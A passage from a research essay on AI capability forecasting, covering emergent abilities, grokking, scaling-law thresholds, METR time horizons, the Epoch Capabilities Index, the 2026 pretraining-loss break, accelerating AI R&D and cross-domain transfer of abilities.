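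Schaeffer's team tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored better than chance. Such progress is easy to miss on a small test, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred problems. The team also found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One rule gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most probable.

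Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they thought the scoring method did not fully explain the sudden gains, partly because some abilities emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that a single mistake could make wrong.

The formula also limits how much the reply can explain. To go from 10% to 90% success on a long answer, a model must cut its errors per step about twentyfold, whatever the exact length. If errors fell only as slowly as the average loss does, this would take hundreds of millions of times the starting computing power at an exponent of 0.15, and an impossibly large amount at 0.05. The reported jumps took far less. Accuracy per step on those tasks must therefore have improved much faster than the average loss, which covers every kind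 of text and changes little when arithmetic improves a lot. Strict scoring explains why the early part of the improvement was invisible, but not why the improvement was so fast.

### Transitions inside networks

Some changes are abrupt on any measure. An induction head is a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Varga" and the word "Captain" comes up again, the head makes "Varga" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the reduction in loss that the models got from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there.

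The scoring rule cannot have created this transition, because loss is continuous and the change was large enough to make a bump in the average loss. There is also good evidence that induction heads caused the change, at least in small models. Single-layer models, which cannot normally form these heads, did not show the change until the team altered their design to make the heads possible. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced how much the models benefited from earlier text. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team had only about 15 snapshots of each and could not run the removal experiment.

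Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", looks even more dramatic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps, then approached perfection after nearly a million.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the change inside the network was gradual. They worked out that a network that had grokked addition in clock arithmetic got its answers by turning numbers into rotations around a circle, and they measured this mechanism throughout training. The network first memorised the examples, then slowly built the rotation mechanism while its score on new problems hardly moved, and finally discarded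 what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier snapshots. The measures can therefore explain a jump afterwards, but they are of little use to a forecaster who does not yet know which mechanism will form.

Ordinary pretraining differs from these toy problems because a model sees most of its text only once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) still found delayed generalisation in ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It happened at different times for different groups of data, and the delay was longer for harder material. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found similar delays for five points of English grammar in much smaller models. These models became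 accurate first on sentences with key phrases that had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on other sentences. The researchers chose grammar tests on which a delay would be measurable, so the result shows that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

Because the transitions come at different times, they can add up to a smooth curve. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly, and each skill removes a small part of the loss. If there are 10,000 skills and each removes a ten-thousandth of the reducible loss, the steps will be too small to see in the total loss.

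A jump during training also does not have to produce a jump between finished models. Large models acquire induction heads perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training, so a developer who compares only finished models of different sizes sees no jump. Comparisons between finished models matter more than changes during training for judging whether the next, larger model will surprise its developers.

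### Thresholds and hidden progress

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to climb.

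For the two exams, Du's team repeated the analysis using the probability the model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. This is the best evidence in these experiments against the view that sudden gains come only from how tests are scored. But beyond the threshold, scores rose gradually instead of jumping.

Later work suggests that models make hidden progress before at least some of these bends. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models partial help with each problem, such as a worked solution with some words blanked out. Without hints, one family of models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, until training reached about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that amount scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with both model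 size and the amount of help.

This regularity let the researchers predict the scores of larger models. In the most successful version, a stronger model influenced the smaller model's choice of each token, and the researchers could vary how much. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times as many to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

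Chance can also produce a jump. Researchers usually train one model at each size, starting from random numbers, so luck can affect whether they see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the typical result jumped once the successful models became the larger group.

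The clusters remained when Zhao's team used a continuous measure based on loss, so strict scoring did not cause them. There was also a real threshold, since no model succeeded with too few layers, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

The team also found two clusters of scores on MMLU after replacing part of an existing language model with random numbers and retraining it 80 times. The lower cluster scored near zero because those models had not learned to answer in the required format, while the upper cluster started at 25%, the level of guessing. The jump between them therefore reflects learning the format more than gaining knowledge.

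### How often task scores are predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see whether scores followed a simple function of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or improved suddenly, so sudden gains account for only some of the exceptions.

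Some of the irregularity came from how researchers set up the tests. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. A trend on a reading test was hidden in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie's team described the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better techniques might overcome.

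Better techniques have already made sudden gains predictable in some cases. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent. With results from many more models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from models that still performed poorly. Loss also tracks ability more reliably when the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same abilities, despite differences in size and architecture. Developers often change their data, so this condition may not hold from one generation of models to the next.

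### Research as a long chain of steps

The experiments suggest that average loss improves smoothly with scale, while particular abilities improve much more steeply. Most of the experiments vary scale and keep the design fixed, so they provide more evidence about the effects of resources than about the effects of design. A new architecture or training method could still produce a jump in capability that scaling laws for the old one would not predict.

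In AI research, the tasks that matter most are those where small gains in accuracy produce large gains in success, because finished work often succeeds or fails as a whole. One false step invalidates a proof, and a single bug can ruin an expensive training run. In a project with 100 steps, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of unaided success from 0.6% to 37%. This also helps explain how time horizons can lengthen quickly. A system with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row, and at 99% accuracy this rises to about 69 steps.

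Researchers notice and fix many of their mistakes, and AI systems can too. Suppose a system gets each step right 90% of the time, tests catch nine out of ten of its errors, and it fixes those. It then completes the 100-step project 37% of the time instead of almost never. With this checking, success rates rise earlier but just as steeply, because the system must still cut its remaining errors about twentyfold to go from 10% to 90% success.

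An AI system's value to a team grows fairly evenly with its accuracy when people can correct its mistakes. If an engineer fixes an error at step 60, the first 59 steps have still saved time. The abrupt change would come in work done without human help, which AI systems would have to do to drive an acceleration alone. Small models and hints might give some warning of that change, but the hints in these experiments came from worked solutions, which don't exist for unsolved research problems.

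## Whether progress at the frontier follows a steady trend

Researchers can change one input at a time in a training experiment, but developers of the strongest models change everything at once, including the model's size, its training data, its training methods and the tools it may use. The record of these frontier models therefore shows the combined effect of these changes. Depending on what they measure, researchers may find a steady trend, a lasting change of slope, or a jump after which progress returns to its old pace.

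### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR timed human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

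A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and almost none of the eight-hour tasks, even if it finishes the one-hour tasks in a few minutes. The first version of the study estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

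METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table compares the doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster over shorter periods, so the time horizon has probably grown faster than a single exponential. (The first row still uses the old tasks for models from before 2023.) But the estimated growth rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time by a fifth, and the new estimate has an uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of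 GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

The estimates are least certain for the longest time horizons. METR had doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. It had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. If that horizon grew for another year, it would reach about 19 hours at the first of the three rates with the new tasks, 37 hours at the second and 92 hours at the third.

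METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The steady exponential trend therefore describes work that a program can check, and it may overstate progress in choosing what to work on.

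### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark becomes useless for tracking progress once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the kind of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI spells out for mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers correctly is

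1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The difference θ − b works like a gap in Elo points, because each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and these two models fix the scale.

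Epoch AI finds a clear change of slope in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. There was also a small jump, from 130 for the best earlier model to 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini. At the old pace, that gain would have taken about 13 months, or 6 to 16 months given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score. AI Impacts required a jump to equal at least ten years of progress at the earlier pace to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

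To test whether a speed-up was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures and checked which best predicted later data left out of the fit. The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all accelerated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions overall. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers have probably not trained for its limit of five attempts and no outside tools, though it also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

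Two straight lines would suggest that a new method raised the pace of progress once, while a hyperbola would suggest a feedback loop that keeps raising it. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so the data are not enough to decide between these explanations. The three measures that show acceleration are also not independent evidence, because all three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

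In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026 that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models then made up most of the frontier. Anthropic's pace of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole did not become four times as fast.

Epoch AI's scores loosely fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year. One strong model at the end of a short series can account for most of an apparent change in the rate.

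METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more data, because Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models on its own version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as progress about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from a new and larger family, with no change of pace afterwards. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation hard to defend, but they still allow for a jump combined with faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well.

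### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of each of its base models (models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained), which companies normally keep secret. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between three equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and therefore proposed that developers track perplexity. OpenAI had measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

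In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%. At these rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break than from 2022 to the break. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

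Scaling laws predict that the yearly drop in loss should shrink, not grow, because when computing power grows by a fixed percentage each year, the reducible loss also falls by a fixed percentage. For the loss to drop seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had previously tripled each year, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which new data centres can't explain. Either OpenAI found exceptionally large improvements in its data and algorithms, or something had slowed the earlier decline, or the measurement is misleading.

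There is good evidence that the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an explanation based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then use the ideas and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. On this account, the break in the trend came from OpenAI catching up on delayed progress, and gw thinks any other explanation has to beat this one.

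This is probably a large part of the explanation, because it accounts for both the flat stretch and the steep one. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a feedback loop would keep it falling fast or make it fall faster. The unreleased model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by November.

Measurement problems may have exaggerated the break. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the new tokeniser could have hidden real progress in the flat period unless OpenAI corrected for it. The tokeniser change could not have caused the steep fall two years later, but a larger share of code in the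 training data could have, because the test sample is all code.

Better data can produce large gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest run used about 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than training a frontier model takes, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI.

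Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still works, which seems right for 2026. But the same record also shows why loss should not be the only measure of progress, since OpenAI's models improved greatly while loss was flat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That difference is about a year and a half of progress at the ECI's recent pace, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

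Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law experiments of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and listed as one of the measure's limits that reinforcement learning does not affect it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much the loss leaves out. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (range 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress in these models did not show up in the loss.

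The sharp fall in loss did not bring a sharp rise in the ECI. From December 2025 to June 2026 the best ECI score rose at about 15 points a year, close to its pace since 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, which sees the same mismatch with its own index, the MCI. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which loss does not capture. It published this in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

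### How steady progress can look like a jump

Scores on some individual benchmarks rose far more abruptly than any of these trends. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported a score of 97.6% on a revised version fourteen months later.

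The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how steady progress can produce such a rise. In the table, a is 1, every question is equally difficult, and ability rises by one unit every two months.

| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% |
| 14 | 3 | 95% |
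| 16 | 4 | 98% |

Ability rises at a constant pace, but the score gains 3 percentage points in the first two months and 23 in the two months before the halfway point. Between months 2 and 16 it rises from 5% to 98%, almost exactly as scores on FrontierMath did. The climb looks sudden because the score changes quickly only while models' ability is close to the test's level of difficulty.

Steady progress could therefore explain the two FrontierMath scores, but they don't rule out a jump in ability, because an S-shaped curve can pass through any two points of this kind. To tell the difference, researchers need scores from the months between, or the same models' results on tests that were neither too hard nor too easy for them. The ECI provides the second kind of evidence, and it shows a fairly straight line up to June 2026.

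The table also holds only if all the questions are equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve flatter. If a test's questions span 28 ECI points in difficulty, the frontier takes two years to cross that range at 14 points a year. If scores climb within a few months, either the questions are close in difficulty or ability rose faster than usual.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with steady progress. The rise from 1% to 70.3% multiplied the odds of success by more than 230, so the odds doubled about once a month for eight months, compared with about every six weeks on FrontierMath. This may be because the environments are very similar in difficulty, so a model that learns to explore one can explore most of them. But a new training method that taught models to explore would produce the same rise, and that would be a real jump in one ability. The score can also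 depend heavily on the surrounding software. The adapted setup raised the same model from 70.3% to 100%.

Open problems in mathematics are even less like an ordinary benchmark. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. At the earlier average rate, resolving 32 would have taken over thirty years, so this would be at least a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

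Steady progress explains part of this, because models would have solved almost none of these problems until they could get every step of a proof right. But famous open problems probably differ widely in difficulty, so the S-shaped curve would predict a gradual start, with models solving a few problems a year before they solved dozens.

A sudden rise in effort may explain the gap. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. No group of mathematicians could have tried so many at once. An attempt on this scale solves every problem already within the model's reach, including some that a slightly weaker model could perhaps have solved months before. As with the pretraining loss, some of the burst may come from a backlog, and the number of solutions per month could fall once the easier problems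 are solved. Progress on the listed problems that are still open would show whether ability is still rising, since they are presumably harder on average.

### What caused the acceleration

There is strong evidence that some kinds of progress have sped up since 2023. The acceleration appears in both the time horizon and the ECI, and it remains when the data are prepared in several different ways. Its cause is much harder to identify, because more computing power, new training methods and help from AI systems would each make a curve steeper.

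Help from AI is very unlikely to explain the change in 2024. As nostalgebraist notes, coding agents were not good enough at the time, and nobody proposed them as the cause. Reinforcement learning is a much better explanation. The change came with the first reasoning models, was strongest on tasks whose answers programs can check, and was barely visible on WeirdML.

A new method can keep progress fast for several years and still be a one-time gain. Developers began with small reinforcement-learning runs, so they could enlarge them much faster than their total computing power was growing. Once these runs take up a large share of that total, they can grow only as fast as it does, and progress would probably slow.

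The causes of Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025 are more disputed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment as saying that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR's reasons are not public. From the outside, nostalgebraist sees no reason to prefer METR's explanation to the simpler one that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

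Growth in computing power also makes it harder to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. After allowing for the growth in computing power used for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. The two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because on this account AI made the extra computing power worth buying by speeding up researchers, who then had more ideas to test.

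The explanations differ most in what they predict next. If a new training method, reinforcement learning, doubled the pace once, each company's scores should continue along a straight line or begin to flatten. If AI systems are driving the research, the pace should rise again as those systems improve, even at companies that adopted reinforcement learning long ago. OpenAI offers the best test because its progress first accelerated two years ago. Its pretraining loss broke from its trend in 2026, but by the middle of that year the growth in its ECI scores had not accelerated again.

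## Whether gains in one ability carry over to others

The measures of AI progress that sped up after 2024 mostly cover programming and mathematics, and AI research draws on the same skills. If AI systems became much better at AI research and at nothing else, the feedback loop could still run, but it would only produce better and better AI researchers. Good described a broader explosion, in which intelligence in general rises, and that requires gains in research skill to carry over to other abilities.

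Gains in one ability might not carry over to others, a possibility Chalmers calls a "correlation obstacle". A system might keep improving at programming without getting any better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers's first reply is that the abilities need to rise together in only one type of AI, not in every possible system. His second is that a system that amplifies one ability doesn't need to gain the others itself, as long as it gains the ability to build systems that have them. For example, a better designer may be no happier, but may be better at designing happy systems.

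Gains in one ability can spread to others in two ways. A model trained on mathematics may itself become better at law, which is direct transfer. Gains can also spread through AI research, because its purpose is to build capable systems. A model that is good only at research may discover a better training method, which developers then use to train a model for law. Direct transfer is much easier to test today.

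### Loops that stay narrow

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capability, so gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while most other work changed little.

Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much each efficiency gain raises it. Suppose efficiency grows by 10% a year, and each 1% of growth raises broad capability by 0.5%. Broad capability then grows by 5% a year. If efficiency growth doubles to 20% but each 1% now adds only 0.2%, broad capability grows by 4% a year, so its growth slows while efficiency growth speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if scaling alone is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back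 other practical skills. They admit that separating the skills this cleanly is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and it could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

A self-improvement loop can also stall if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute at first, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if it needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. The result is a temporary "growth spurt" that ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

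### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers often summarise such data with principal component analysis. They put the scores on a common scale and find the weighted sum that varies most between models. The larger the share of the total variance this sum accounts for, the better a single number can stand in for the whole set. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the share was 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded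 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks, relies on the same regularity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds that the pattern left after removing the main dimension distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. A company's training choices can therefore shift a model's profile, even though one number describes most of the data. Not every study finds a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

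A common factor in scores is weak evidence that gains in one ability carry over to others, because newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better algorithms, which can raise every score separately. Suppose there is no transfer between ten abilities, and a model's score for each is the sum of a part that reflects the developer's resources, which is the same for all ten, and a part that is independent for each ability. If the standard deviation of the resource part across models is three times that of the independent part, any two scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the first principal component accounts for 91% of the variance. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 55% of the variance.

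Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the factors researchers extract often stand in for model size. This may also explain why the first component is so much larger for AI models than for people, for whom the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. The models in these samples may differ more in resources than people do.

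### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can test for transfer directly by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on another. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. The models' scores on a 2025 school mathematics competition rose by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points. Their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, also rose, by 6.8 and 5.8 points. Further training on code alone raised the programming scores again, with little or no loss in mathematics.

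Whether gains carry over depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. To find out why, the team trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities, and their internal workings changed much more.

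Reinforcement learning on one ability can also weaken others. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues found that models trained to reason often became worse at following instructions, such as limits on answer length, especially when they wrote long chains of reasoning.

How much training in one field helps in another also depends on the field being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained in other fields. They made substantial progress on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in those data, only when trained in the same field.

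Much of the transfer between abilities may come from drawing out what a model already learned in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family with randomly assigned rewards, which gave it no information about which answers were right. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families often gained nothing from random rewards. A model that improves in one subject after training on another may therefore have adopted a way of working that makes better use of what it already knew, rather than carried over a new skill.

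Such gains are real, but they probably stop once a model uses its existing knowledge well. The experiments also used small models and short training runs by the standards of 2026, so they provide little evidence on whether much longer training builds new skills that transfer.

### Uneven abilities in the best models

If gains in one ability carried over strongly to others, a model that can prove difficult theorems should rarely fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each group started from a question that at least three of four people had solved and at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

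The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counts a group of four variants as passed only if the model is right on all four tries at each variant. Part of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers instead of one. If a model had an independent 3% chance of failing each try, it would pass only 61% of the groups. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

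Nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 tries. On a single try, people averaged about 91% on the starting questions of the final groups, which is below the best models' overall accuracy. The results therefore show that people and the best models have different strengths, not that the best models are worse at easy tasks in general. People did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematics and following rules step by step (76%), while models averaged 83% on the first category and 98% on the second. The human and model question sets differed, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do worse in categories where people did better.

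Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses. The table gives some of Kelly and colleagues' scores on the strict measure. Each model was tested at its highest tested reasoning effort unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Mathematics and step-by-step rules | Vision |
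|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 97.5% | 69.9% |
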